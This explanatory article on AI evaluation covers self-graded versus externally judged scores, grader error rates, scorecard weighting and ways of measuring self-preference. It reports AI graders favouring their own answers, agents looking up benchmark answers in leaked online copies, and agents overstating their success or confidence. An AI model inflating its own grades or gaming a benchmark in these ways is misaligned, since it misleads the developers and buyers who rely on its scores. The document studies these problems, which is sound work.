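# Comparing self-graded reliability scores with externally judged security scores in AI evaluation

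## The two kinds of score and the mistake of subtracting one from the other

To evaluate an AI system, an evaluator gives it inputs, grades its outputs by a rule, and reports a score. Developers and buyers use these scores to choose between models and to decide which tasks to give them. Many reports list several scores side by side, commonly including reliability, meaning how dependably a system does its task correctly, and security, meaning how well it resists people who try to make it misbehave. RiskRubric, a public scorecard for AI models, has both. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) lists more than 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 adversarial prompts for each model. The reliability rating is based on how much the outputs vary, and the security rating on attempts to break the model. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), the industry body behind the scorecard,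 a formula then converts the indicators for each heading into a score from 0 to 100 and a letter grade.

The difference between two scores is hard to interpret even when outsiders produce both, and harder still when the reliability score comes from the tested model grading its own answers. People are tempted to subtract them anyway because both scores use the same range.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, grades its own answers and passes 920 of them, so its table shows 92 for reliability. Testers also run a set of attacks against it. A second model judges the outcome of each attack and finds that the first model resisted 61% of them, so the table shows 61 for security. A reader who subtracts one score from the other gets 31 points and will probably conclude that the model is more reliable than it is secure. That may be true, but the gap could also come from the graders, the items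 or the scales, and the table gives no way to tell these explanations apart.

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items, each of which is a single question or problem. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI developer Anthropic, a grader is the logic that scores some aspect of a system's performance. A person can also do this job, as can a language model, which reads the answer, usually with the item and a rubric, and returns a verdict. A rubric is the set of written criteria that the grader applies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) shows why its wording matters. A rubric that asks for "high quality" leaves each grader to decide what that means, whereas a rule that an answer passes only if it does everything the task requested, breaks no stated constraint and supports its factual claims gives two graders something they can compare. A scoring regime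 consists of the items, the grader, the rule, the scale and the evidence that the grader sees. The invented model's two scores come from two different regimes.

Both scores can contain grading errors. Suppose the invented model answered 800 of its 1,000 questions correctly and, when grading itself, passed all 800 along with 120 of the 200 wrong answers. The table would still show 92, but 12 of those points would come from grading error. The judge of the attacks can also err, by counting a harmless reply as a successful attack or by missing a real one, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 61.

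The two scores also use different items, and somebody chose how hard to make them. Easier attacks would raise the security score and harder questions would lower the reliability score, without any change in the model. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy over the larger population of similar questions. An evaluator can name such a population for the 1,000 questions, such as the questions that a company's customers ask. It is much less clear what population a set of attacks represents, since attackers look for whatever works. No natural population contains both the questions and the attacks, so there is no common level of difficulty to hold constant.

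The two scores also measure different things. One is a share of answers and the other a share of attacks, and a point on one need not matter as much as a point on the other. For example, a wrong answer may lead to a refund, while a successful attack may expose a customer database. Scores also depend on the rule for counting attempts. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of single attempts succeeds in three attempts out of three only about 42% of the time, so the same behaviour can score 75 or 42. In *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, Le (2026) reviewed 151 works and declined to pool measures such as accuracy and time-to-compromise because a single number would have had no interpretation. The 31-point difference between the two scores likewise has no clear interpretation.

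The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for outside evaluators on behalf of nine countries and the European Union, recommends scoring outputs with the same criteria, rubrics and graders, so that a comparison reflects differences in the outputs and not in the judging. The guide covers comparisons across models, versions and dates and excludes adversarial testing, but the same reasoning applies to comparing self-graded reliability scores with externally judged security scores. It also applies to comparing models' self-graded scores with each other, since each model's score comes from a different grader.

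### Where a verdict comes from

Behind every score stand single verdicts, and a verdict can come from the tested model, another model, a human expert or a reference check.

A self-grade is the tested model's verdict on its own answer. An error that produced the answer can also affect the grade. For example, a model that learned the wrong year for the Peace of Westphalia, 1649 instead of 1648, will answer 1649 and then probably mark that answer correct. More generally, as Jarmak points out, a self-assessment comes from the same process that is being evaluated. The model may also show self-preference, which means grading its own output more generously than other output.

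Self-grades are not always called self-grades. *Learning from Self-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a training method in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems. The model as it stood before training rates each attempt from 1 to 5. The method rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1, multiplies it by the model's confidence in that rating, and uses the product, called "judged reliability", to weight the attempt in training. This is close to a self-grade but not strictly one, because the judge is an earlier version of the model that made the attempt. The score is for internal use, and nobody publishes it as a fact about the product. The paper separately compares the ratings with outside assessments of quality.

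Another model can do the grading instead. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of "knowledge reliability", uses a separate model to grade each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not answered. This grader was chosen after several candidates were compared with human grading. It is external to most of the models it grades, but it would be grading itself if an evaluator ran the same model on the benchmark.

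Evaluators commonly check other graders against the verdicts of human experts. Anthropic calls the quality of expert grading the gold standard, but notes that it is expensive and slow, and that enough experts are hard to find. Experts also disagree. Jarmak notes that five experts can share an interpretation that another qualified group would reject, and recommends keeping each expert's original label next to the settled one.

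A reference check compares the result with something fixed independently of the tested model, such as a known answer, a suite of software tests, or the final state of a database. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Within their limits, reference checks are easy to repeat and hard to dispute. A check that looks for one exact wording will fail a correct answer that is worded differently. A check also establishes only what it measures, and Jarmak mentions a test-running program that reports success after finding no tests to run.

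These sources can be combined. For example, a language model may check an answer against a fixed answer key, which is a much narrower task than judging from its own knowledge whether the answer is right. The invented model had no key, and giving it one would have done more to prevent the Westphalia error than changing the grader.

### Reliability, repeatability and validity

The word "reliability" is also confusing because different fields use it for different things. Engineers use it for a property of the system. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) cites an international standard that defines it, roughly, as performing as required without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. The comment then divides the reliability of AI agents into consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability (whether the agent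 can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad the failures are).

A scorecard may cover only part of reliability. RiskRubric's output variance, as Sima describes it, measures consistency, so a system that gave the same wrong answer every time would score well on it. *AA-Omniscience* measures recall of facts together with willingness to abstain when unsure. The invented model's 92 is a pass rate over single answers and doesn't measure how results vary across repeated runs. Three columns headed "reliability" could therefore rank the same models in three different orders even if none of them contained a mistake.

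Repeatability is how closely a grader's scores match when it grades the same thing again. Psychometrics and many papers on model judges also call this reliability, but some of the statistics borrowed from psychometrics do not describe the grader. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives the example of KR-20, which measures how much a test's yes-or-no items vary together. Its value depends largely on the collection of responses, and an error-free scorer would produce the same value. A figure labeled "judge reliability" in a technical appendix may therefore describe neither the judge nor the system being tested.

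A score is valid if it measures what its publisher says it measures. A grader can be perfectly repeatable without producing valid scores. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes a judge that compares two answers, A and B, and always prefers whichever is in position A. If the better answer comes first in half of 50 pairs, the judge picks the better answer in 25 of them, as a coin would on average. If the evaluator runs the same pairs again, the judge returns the same 50 verdicts, so its agreement with itself is 100%. Evaluators can detect this fault by swapping the order of the answers, but not by repeating the test in the same order.

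*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) generalizes this into two requirements. A verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the relevant quality, and it should change when a small edit does. For example, rewording the Westphalia answer should not affect its mark, but changing 1648 to 1649 should. A grader that passes every answer would always meet the first requirement but fail the second. The self-grader that learned the wrong date in training would change its mark in the wrong direction, failing 1648 and passing 1649.

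### Counting a grader's errors

An evaluator measures how good a grader is by comparing a sample of its verdicts with a trusted reference. Sensitivity is the share of good results that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of bad results that it fails. Raw agreement, which Norman and colleagues call exact match, is the share of all items on which the grader and the reference give the same verdict. Jarmak gives an example with 100 items and two raters, one of which serves as the reference here.

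| | Reference: good | Reference: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Grader fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The grader and the reference agree on 90 of the 100 items. The grader passed 85 of the 90 good results, a sensitivity of about 94%, but it also passed 5 of the 10 bad ones, a specificity of 50%. (Jarmak treats a defect as the positive case, which swaps the two rates.) Its 90% pass rate is exactly right only because the five good results it failed offset the five bad ones it passed. The errors cancel by chance, and the pass rate would be wrong if the proportion of good and bad results changed.

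Cohen's kappa is an attempt to discount agreement that would arise anyway. If grader and reference each kept their habit of passing 90 items in 100, but did so independently of one another, they would both pass 81 items and both fail 1, and so agree on 82. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond that level, divided by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond it:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

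A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A grader that passes every item without reading it would also agree with the reference on 90 of these 100 items, but its specificity and kappa would both be zero.

Kappa depends on how common good and bad results are, so values from samples with different mixes are not directly comparable. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), which proposes a procedure for checking model judges, notes that a weighted form of kappa can look low when most cases fall into one category, even if the judge and the expert agree on most of them, and so reports raw agreement beside it. Kappa also does not show the direction of the errors, which matters most for a self-graded score, so specificity is the figure to ask for. In the earlier invented example, the self-grader had 100% sensitivity, 88% raw agreement and only 40% specificity. Someone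 who saw just the first two figures might well have accepted the score of 92. An evaluator who knows both error rates can sometimes correct a score, but only if the rates come from comparable items.

### Why evaluators use self-grades at all

Cost is the most obvious reason to grade with a model. RAND, the policy research organisation, says the high cost and slow speed of expert grading limit the evaluation of language models at scale, and that traditional automatic metrics fail on open-ended tasks scored with a rubric. These tasks often have no reference answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts model judges with detailed rubrics where a program cannot verify the answer, as long as evaluators validate the judge against human verdicts on a representative sample.

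Anthropic's documentation advises developers to prefer many automatically graded questions, with a slightly weaker signal, over fewer questions carefully graded by hand. This is sensible when the grader's errors are random, since they tend to average out in a comparison, but it does not help when the errors lean in one direction. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error on the invented model's score of 92 is less than two points either way at the usual 95% level, but that margin accounts only for chance in which questions were selected. A lenient grader would be just as lenient over 10,000 questions, so adding questions would narrow the margin without correcting the inflated score.

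These are all reasons to use a model as the judge, but they don't by themselves favour the tested model over another. The main reason to use the tested model is convenience, since it is already running and a second model would add expense and setup. *Learning from Self-Generated Responses* gives efficiency as its reason for reusing the initial model instead of a larger external one. That may be a reasonable trade-off for weighting training examples, but a published score has to meet a higher standard because its readers will take it as evidence about the model.

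The remaining reason is that agents already grade themselves as they work. An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a browser or a program that runs code, and at some point it has to decide whether it has finished. The log records that decision, so an evaluator can get a success rate with little extra work by counting "task complete" messages. Researchers at Princeton University instead recommend recording an agent's confidence in its own work and comparing it with what actually happened. This tests the self-assessment itself and relies on another source to judge whether the task succeeded.

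## Tracing how each score in a table was produced

To find out whether two scores are comparable, an evaluator has to trace each one back to the behaviour it came from. It helps to ask seven questions, in the order the work happened: what the testers ran, who chose the items, who graded, what evidence the grader saw, whether the grader had a reference, what happened to refusals and missing verdicts, and how the result became a number from 0 to 100. The answers are usually in an appendix or the evaluation code rather than beside the table. If an answer is missing, the score can still be useful, but not for every purpose.

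### Seven questions about one score

The name at the start of a row may refer to a bare model or to an agent that combines the model with instructions and tools. The evaluator should record which one was tested, along with the version, settings and date. Without that record, readers can't assume that two scores in the same row come from the same system, or that either applies to the product on sale.

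The choice of items also affects a score, because a developer can raise it without changing the grader by dropping questions the system answered badly. If the source of the items is unknown, a reader cannot assume the score would hold for customers' questions or against real attackers.

The grader entry should name the person, program or model that graded the answers, and the version if it is a model. If the grader is unknown, a reader cannot tell whether the score is self-graded or externally judged, and cannot attribute a gap between two columns to the tested model. If one model grades a column that includes its own answers, its own row is self-graded and the other rows are externally judged.

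The evidence a grader receives about a system's behaviour is separate from the reference, or right answer, that it compares the evidence with. The evidence may be an agent's closing message, the full log of its actions or the final state of a database. A closing message shows only what the agent claims, so if the evidence is unknown, the score can't be used as a rate of completed tasks. If nobody says whether the grader had a reference, the score is the share of results that the grader approved, and a reader shouldn't call it accuracy.

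A refusal usually counts as a failure on an ordinary question and as a success on an attack, so a model that refuses more often tends to lose reliability points and gain security points. One remedy is to test both kinds of request together. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis does this in its Safety Index, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). If readers don't know how refusals were scored, they can't tell whether a model resists attacks or is reluctant to answer in general.

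Verdicts go missing when a run times out or when a model judge returns output the scoring program cannot read. Suppose the invented model faced 500 attacks, its judge gave usable verdicts on only 400, and the model resisted 244 of those. Leaving out the other 100 gives the published 61%. Counting all 100 as resisted would give 69%, and counting them all as successful attacks would give 49%. A reader who knows neither how missing verdicts were counted nor how many there were cannot rely on score differences smaller than that range.

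The last step is converting the results to a number. If the conversion rule is unknown, a reader should not subtract the score from another or average the two, because the same number can stand for very different results. For example, *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) presents SkillTester, a tool that publishes a utility score and a security score for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that a user can add to an agent. For utility, the tool runs each task with and without the skill. The task scores 0 if the agent fails with the skill or never uses it, and 100 if the agent succeeds only with the skill. If the agent succeeds both ways, the score depends on how much time and how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) it uses with the skill compared with without it. Equal use scores 50, and halving both scores about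 75. For security, the tool runs a separate set of probes in three groups and averages the three pass rates.

A skill that completes every task at the same cost as the unaided agent gets 50 for utility, while a skill that passes every probe gets 100 for security. One skill could do both, and subtracting its scores would show a 50-point deficit even though it had failed no task or probe. Wang and colleagues sensibly tell readers to take the outputs "dimension by dimension". They count a timeout as a failure and state that a refusal can be the expected result in a boundary case. They require written pass criteria for each task but do not say who or what applies them, so the entry for the grader is blank.

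### The Princeton measures of agent reliability

Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide agent reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and they measured all four in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Their documentation covers nearly all of the seven questions. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each in the same agent software on tasks written by other researchers. The tasks were 165 GAIA questions that call for web browsing and file handling, and 26 simulated requests to an airline's customer service from τ-bench. The researchers left out another 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in that set. Every agent attempted every task five times. A reference check judged success by comparing the final database with the correct one in τ-bench, and the agent's answer with a known answer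 in GAIA.

Consistency comes from the repeated runs. If p̂ is the share of an agent's five runs at a task that succeeded, and T is the number of tasks, then outcome consistency is

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. It scores 0.36 if it succeeds in four and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The full consistency score averages this figure with two others from the logs, which measure how similar the agent's actions were from run to run and how steady its costs were.

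An agent can have high outcome consistency and still usually be wrong. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of the 15 agents has 16.7% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy has a consistency of 0.55. An inaccurate agent can also score high on robustness, which is the ratio of accuracy under altered conditions, such as failing tools or reworded instructions, to ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The least accurate agent scores 1.00 for robustness to faults.

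The trace should also record the version of the method, because the tracker's methods have changed. An earlier formula for outcome consistency gave 0 to every task on which the five runs did not all agree, so four successes out of five scored 0 then and 0.36 now. The researchers also found that some agents had looked up GAIA's answers in online copies of the benchmark, and they closed that route and two other leaks. These changes affect scores independently of any progress in the models.

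For predictability, the agent does assess itself. After it finishes a task, the software asks it to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100, and c is that rating divided by 100. The reference check sets y to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Rabanser and colleagues compute three measures from these pairs of c and y.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. The researchers sort the N results into bins of similar confidence. For each bin b, which holds n_b results, they take the gap between the average confidence c̄_b and the success rate ȳ_b:

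P_cal = 1 − Σ_b (n_b / N) · |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Discrimination is the agent's ability to tell its successes from its failures. The measure pairs every success i with every failure j and counts the pairs in which the success had the higher confidence:

P_AUROC = [Σ_i Σ_j 1(c_i > c_j)] / (n_succ · n_fail)

Here n_succ and n_fail are the numbers of successes and failures, and 1(...) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The third measure is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome:

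P_brier = 1 − (1/T) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

The overall predictability score is P_brier alone.

All three measures test the agent's opinion of its work against an outcome determined by a program, whereas a self-grade uses that opinion as the outcome. Overconfidence therefore affects the two kinds of score in opposite ways. Suppose again that the invented model answered 800 of its 1,000 questions correctly and states the same confidence in every answer.

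| Stated confidence | Score if its opinion is the outcome | Accuracy by reference check | P_cal | P_brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 92% | 92 | 80 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Moving from 80% to 100% confidence raises the score in the second column by 20 points but lowers P_brier by 0.04. A model cannot improve its predictability by reporting more confidence than its accuracy justifies.

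P_brier depends on accuracy, but it is not an accuracy score. An agent that succeeds at a rate p, and always states exactly that rate, scores 1 − p(1 − p). That is 0.75 if it is right half the time, and about 0.95 if it is right either 95% or 5% of the time. Errors in the answer key also affect the score, because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues saw predictability improve noticeably when they removed the faulty airline tasks. The trace should also note that if the agent's reply contains no readable number, the software substitutes an estimate based on how many errors occurred during the run. Those values are not self-assessments, and an evaluator should ask how many were substituted.

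Safety has a different grader. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads the log of each run with a list of constraints, such as refunding the correct amount, and reports any violations and their severity. It has rules to apply but no answer key. The safety score is

R_Saf = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity in those tasks)

Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so an agent with high-severity violations in 10% of its tasks and an agent with low-severity ones in 40% both score 0.90. The conversion also lowers some severity ratings. The instructions given to GPT-4o describe 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale as high severity, with exposure of personal data as an example, but the formula counts everything up to 8 as medium at most. Rabanser and colleagues list their use of a model judge as a limitation. They also exclude adversarial attacks, so this is not a security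 score. They keep safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters.

Princeton University's *Agent* page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gives the agent scores of 0.61 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.95 for robustness on one of the two benchmarks. These average to its reliability score of 0.79. On the same benchmark, its accuracy is 62.8% and its safety score is 1.00. The reliability score averages measures based on logs and reference checks, while the safety score is based on GPT-4o's verdicts, so subtracting 0.79 from 1.00 would compare scores produced in different ways.

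### RiskRubric's pillars

RiskRubric is harder to trace. In *RiskRubric*, Reavis (2025) explains how the scorecard collects evidence for three of its indicators, none of which appears to belong to the reliability pillar. For prompt injection, which is text crafted to override a model's instructions, the testing software logs transcripts in which the model ignored its restrictions or revealed hidden instructions. For misinformation, it compares outputs with trusted references, and for leaks of personal data, it tags outputs by severity. The misinformation indicator has the code SF2, which suggests that factual accuracy counts towards safety, so a buyer who wants to know how often a model is right may need to look outside the "reliability" column.

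The reliability pillar is based on the output variance that Sima describes, but the Cloud Security Alliance does not say in its announcements who or what judges that variance. A program could compare the wording of the outputs, or a model could decide whether two differently worded outputs mean the same thing. Nothing in the announcements rules out the tested model as that judge. The correct entry for the grader is "not stated", because calling the score either self-graded or externally judged would be a guess. Reavis refers to a white paper on the methodology, which is the obvious place to look for the answer.

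The weights are public. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) announced a revision in June 2026 that keeps the number of pillars at six but replaces one and changes the weight of each.

| Pillar | Weight in 2025 | Weight from June 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency | none | 16% | +16 |
| Safety | 15% | 16% | +1 |
| Transparency | 15% | 16% | +1 |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% | −4 |
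| Reliability | 20% | 16% | −4 |
| Security | 25% | 20% | −5 |
| Reputation | 5% | none | −5 |

The revised scheme adds a pillar for excessive agency, which concerns whether a system stays within its scope. A model that scored 90 on each of the original pillars and 40 on the new one would drop from 90 to 82 overall without any change in its behaviour. The revised scheme also adjusts scores for the type of service, so readers cannot recompute a total from the table alone.

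The pillars may also have changed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) derives scores from impact, likelihood and attack success rates, which seems quite different from output variance. An evaluator should check what the reliability pillar now measures before comparing a 2025 score with a later one.

The original scorecard used a single scanner, or testing engine. Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (2026) moves to several scanners run by independent partners and adds a confidence index. Catteddu describes the index as depending on how many distinct scanners contributed to a score. More scanners provide more evidence, but counting them doesn't show whether their scores agreed. Two scanners that returned 60 and 90 would count the same as two that both returned 75.

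Scanner operators also have duties that would fill several gaps in the trace. They must keep the raw test records for audit, declare which methodology version they use, disclose when they score their own or an affiliate's product, and produce reasonably stable scores when they repeat a test. Catteddu does not list naming the grader among these duties. Tumeryk (2026), one of the first three operators, reports that its chief executive co-wrote the concept paper and worked on the scoring methodology. The trace should record that the company helped write the rules it now applies, though this isn't evidence of bias.

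### Changing the judge while the answers stay fixed

A finance experiment gives some idea of how much an unnamed grader could affect a score. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored one set of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 three times, each time with a different model as judge.

| Judge | Knowledge retrieval | Analytical reasoning | Options trading | Crypto trading | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
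| Gemini-3-Flash | 78.2 | 81.7 | 58.8 | 47.1 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.6 | 87.3 | 62.1 | 47.4 | 61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4 | 68.3 | 55.7 | 47.4 | 55.2 |
| Range | 28.8 | 19.0 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 11.3 |

When the judge was switched between Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the knowledge retrieval score moved by 28.8 points, although the answers were identical. That score depends partly on a judge with a rubric. The crypto trading score moved by 0.3 points, because it is calculated from returns, risk and losses in a simulated market. The gap between the two scores was 31 points with Gemini-3-Flash as judge and 2 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The invented model's gap between reliability and security is also 31 points.

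The experiment used only 18 retrieval tasks, 6 crypto tasks and one model's answers from a single run, so the exact ranges may not apply to other tests. The direction of the finding is easier to trust because the judges scored the same answers, so little besides the judge could explain the differences. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) reports that security scores also vary between evaluators, by up to 33% in either direction.

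GPT-5.2 also judged the 12 models on the benchmark's main leaderboard, including itself. The rubric-based parts of its score are therefore self-graded, while the other 11 models had an external judge. GPT-5.2 came third, 2.4 points behind the leader, a much smaller margin than the 11.3 points by which its overall score varied between judges.

Scores produced without a judge can also be invalid. Seven of the 12 models scored between about 32 and 34 in crypto trading under all four market conditions, including one with false signals designed to mislead traders. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models followed a fixed strategy, such as hardly trading at all, so their steady scores may not reflect robustness to manipulation.

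### A form for each score

An evaluator can fill in the form below once for each score, noting the document or file that supports each entry. "Not stated" is a valid entry and better than a guess. The last two columns apply the form to the invented model.

| Field | What to enter | Reliability: 92 | Security: 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System tested | Model or agent, version, settings, tools, date | Model; version and settings not stated | Same model name; version and settings not stated |
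| Items | Number, source, who chose them | 1,000 questions; source not stated | Attacks; number and source not stated |
| Grader | Person, program or model, with version | The tested model | A second model; version not stated |
| Evidence seen | Answer, full log or final state | Its own answers | Outcome of each attack; form not stated |
| Reference | Answer key, software tests, target state or none | None | Not stated |
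| Refusals and missing verdicts | Rule for each, and how many | Not stated | Not stated |
| Conversion to 0–100 | Formula, weights, caps, version of the method | Answers passed ÷ questions × 100 | Attacks resisted ÷ attacks × 100; treatment of missing verdicts not stated |

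## How much a model favours its own answers when it grades them

The invented model gave itself the 92 in its table without an answer key. Such a score can be too high because the model grades all answers leniently. It can also be too high because the model is more generous to its own answers than to others, which is called self-preference. Recent estimates of self-preference range from slightly below zero to about 13 points out of 100, so a reader needs to know where an estimate comes from before applying it to a new model.

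### Blind spots and familiar text

A model may overlook an error because it lacks the knowledge that would have prevented it. For example, a model that learned 1649 instead of 1648 as the year of the Peace of Westphalia would accept the wrong date in another model's answer as readily as in its own. But the errors a model has learned appear far more often in its own answers than in other models' answers, so this lack of knowledge looks like favouritism in the overall scores.

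Models are poor at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones on questions they often get wrong. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, had five models attempt maths and science problems many times each and measured how often a model rated a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same problem. Guessing would score 50%. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was right in about a third of its attempts. When it stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, it ranked correct answers above wrong ones only 52% of the time. A second method, which uses the probability the model gives to the word "True", reached 57%. Across all the models and problem sets, the second method scored between 44% and 72%. Another grader might not have done better, since hard problems are hard for most graders.

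*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Roytburg and others that attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to graders' uncertainty about how good the answers are. If that is right, most apparent favouritism arises because the material is hard to grade.

A model may also prefer text that resembles its own. Researchers described this bias in 2023, and by 2024 they had proposed two explanations: that judges recognise their own output, or that they prefer text they find predictable, which includes most of what they write. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of style by having a third model rewrite both answers in the same style before a judge compared them. This cut the bias of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, from 18.7 points to 7.2. The rewriting hardly changed the content,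 so wording probably accounted for much of the original bias.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An answer key helps with a blind spot, while a different grader or a change of style helps with a preference for familiar text. A different grader may not help much with a blind spot, because models share many errors. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked at criteria that every tested model had failed, so the only correct verdict was "fail". Five judges from different model families still agreed with each other more than chance would predict, which means they tended to pass the same bad outputs.

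### Why a raw difference proves neither

When a model scores its own answers higher than another grader does, it may be favouring itself, but it may also grade all answers more leniently, or the other grader may be biased.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered the same 500 prompts, and each then picked the better of the two answers to every prompt. Qwen picked its own answer 52.3% of the time, Llama picked Qwen's 50.0% of the time, and a panel of three other models picked Qwen's 54.5% of the time. The comparison with Llama suggests that Qwen mildly favoured its own answers, but the comparison with the panel suggests that Qwen slightly underrated them. Llama picked its own answer 50.0% of the time, against the panel's 45.5%, so by the panel's standard it was Llama that favoured its own answers, if either model did. With only 500 prompts,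 differences this small could also be due to chance.

A model may grade its own answers higher than other models' answers because its own really are better, so the gap between those grades is not a reliable measure of favouritism either. In the study by Chae and colleagues, ten models each chose sets of story elements and then graded all the models' sets, including their own, on a scale from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, rating its own sets 1.09 points higher than the other models' sets. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets among the best.

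### Three ways to isolate self-preference

One approach is to compare the judge with gold judgments, which are verdicts that the evaluator trusts more than the judge's. Chen and colleagues define the DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, as

DBG = (own answer's win rate with the model as judge) − (own answer's win rate with gold judges)

A positive score indicates self-preference. Qwen's score in the example is 52.3 − 54.5 = −2.2. Each verdict is a choice between two answers, so a judge's general leniency doesn't affect the score. The method relies on the gold judgments being right. Chen and colleagues used the majority verdict of a panel of three models and checked it against human judgments on 100 prompts. The panel and the people gave one model similar win rates, 66% and 63%, but agreed on the winner in only 74 of the 100 cases. That level of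 agreement is enough to detect a bias of 20 points but not one of 2.

Regression on human scores suits judges that give each answer a score of its own. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models, with scores from three people and from the same nine models as judges. Leaving out a term for the quality being rated, such as completeness or helpfulness, their equation for each judge is

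judge's score = a + b × (human score) + g × (own answer) + f × (same family) + error

"Own answer" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. "Same family" is 1 if a related model from the same developer wrote it. The constant a accounts for the judge's leniency, and b is how closely its scores follow the human scores. Self-preference is g, the extra score the judge gives its own answer when human-rated quality is the same. In their illustration, a is 0, b is 0.8 and g is 0.25. If two answers have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

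If the human scores are noisy, the regression corrects for only part of the difference in quality, and some of the remainder can end up in g. A model that writes better answers would then seem to favour itself. All three annotators agreed on 81% of items in this study, but most scores were high, so some agreement was likely by chance. Agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

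The last method needs no people and no gold judgments. Every model grades every model's answers, and the results go into a matrix with a row for each grader and a column for each model graded. The evaluator then removes the row and column averages. Take one cell on the diagonal, where a model has graded itself:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Score the model gave itself | 80 |
| Average score all graders gave this model | 70 |
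| Average score this model gave as a grader | 74 |
| Average of the whole matrix | 68 |

The model's answers are 2 points better than average (70 − 68), and as a grader it is 6 points more lenient than average (74 − 68). Without any favouritism, it should therefore have given itself 68 + 2 + 6 = 76. It gave itself 80, so the residual is

80 − 70 − 74 + 68 = 4

Comparing the self-grade of 80 with the average of 70 would give a bias of 10 points, but 6 of those are ordinary leniency. The residual understates self-preference because the self-grade is included in the averages it is compared with. If all the models favour themselves equally, the residual is too low by a quarter with four models and by a tenth with ten. The method also treats the graders' average as the measure of quality, so it cannot detect an error that all the graders share.

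These methods separate self-preference from answer quality and leniency, but they do not show whether a grader favours its own answers because it misses its own errors or because it scores familiar text higher. Giving every grader the correct answer should prevent many of the missed errors, so any remaining bias is more likely to come from the text's familiarity.

### Eleven models grading one another

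Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, built the largest of these matrices while studying how well models answer questions about images that arrive in pieces. Eleven models with publicly available weights produced 158,400 conversations, and each model graded all of them, which gave 1.74 million verdicts. The judges saw a reference answer and decided whether the model's final answer matched it.

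After Teja and colleagues removed the row and column averages, all eleven models had a positive residual for their own answers, averaging 2.6 points. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model in the study, had a residual of 12.9 points, and Ministral-3-8B had the smallest, at 0.5. If there were no self-preference and each sign were a coin toss, all eleven would be positive about once in 2,000 tries. This is fairly convincing evidence that these models favoured their own answers even when they were given the correct one.

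Self-grading did not help all weak models equally, although Teja and colleagues say that it lifts the bottom of the ranking. When the models saw the complete image and question at once, a majority vote of the judges gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B 40.8% and Ministral-3-8B 46.3%, the two lowest scores among the eleven. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the largest bonus from grading itself and Ministral-3-8B had the smallest, a difference of 12.4 points. Their scores differ by only 5.5 points, so self-preference alone could have reversed their order.

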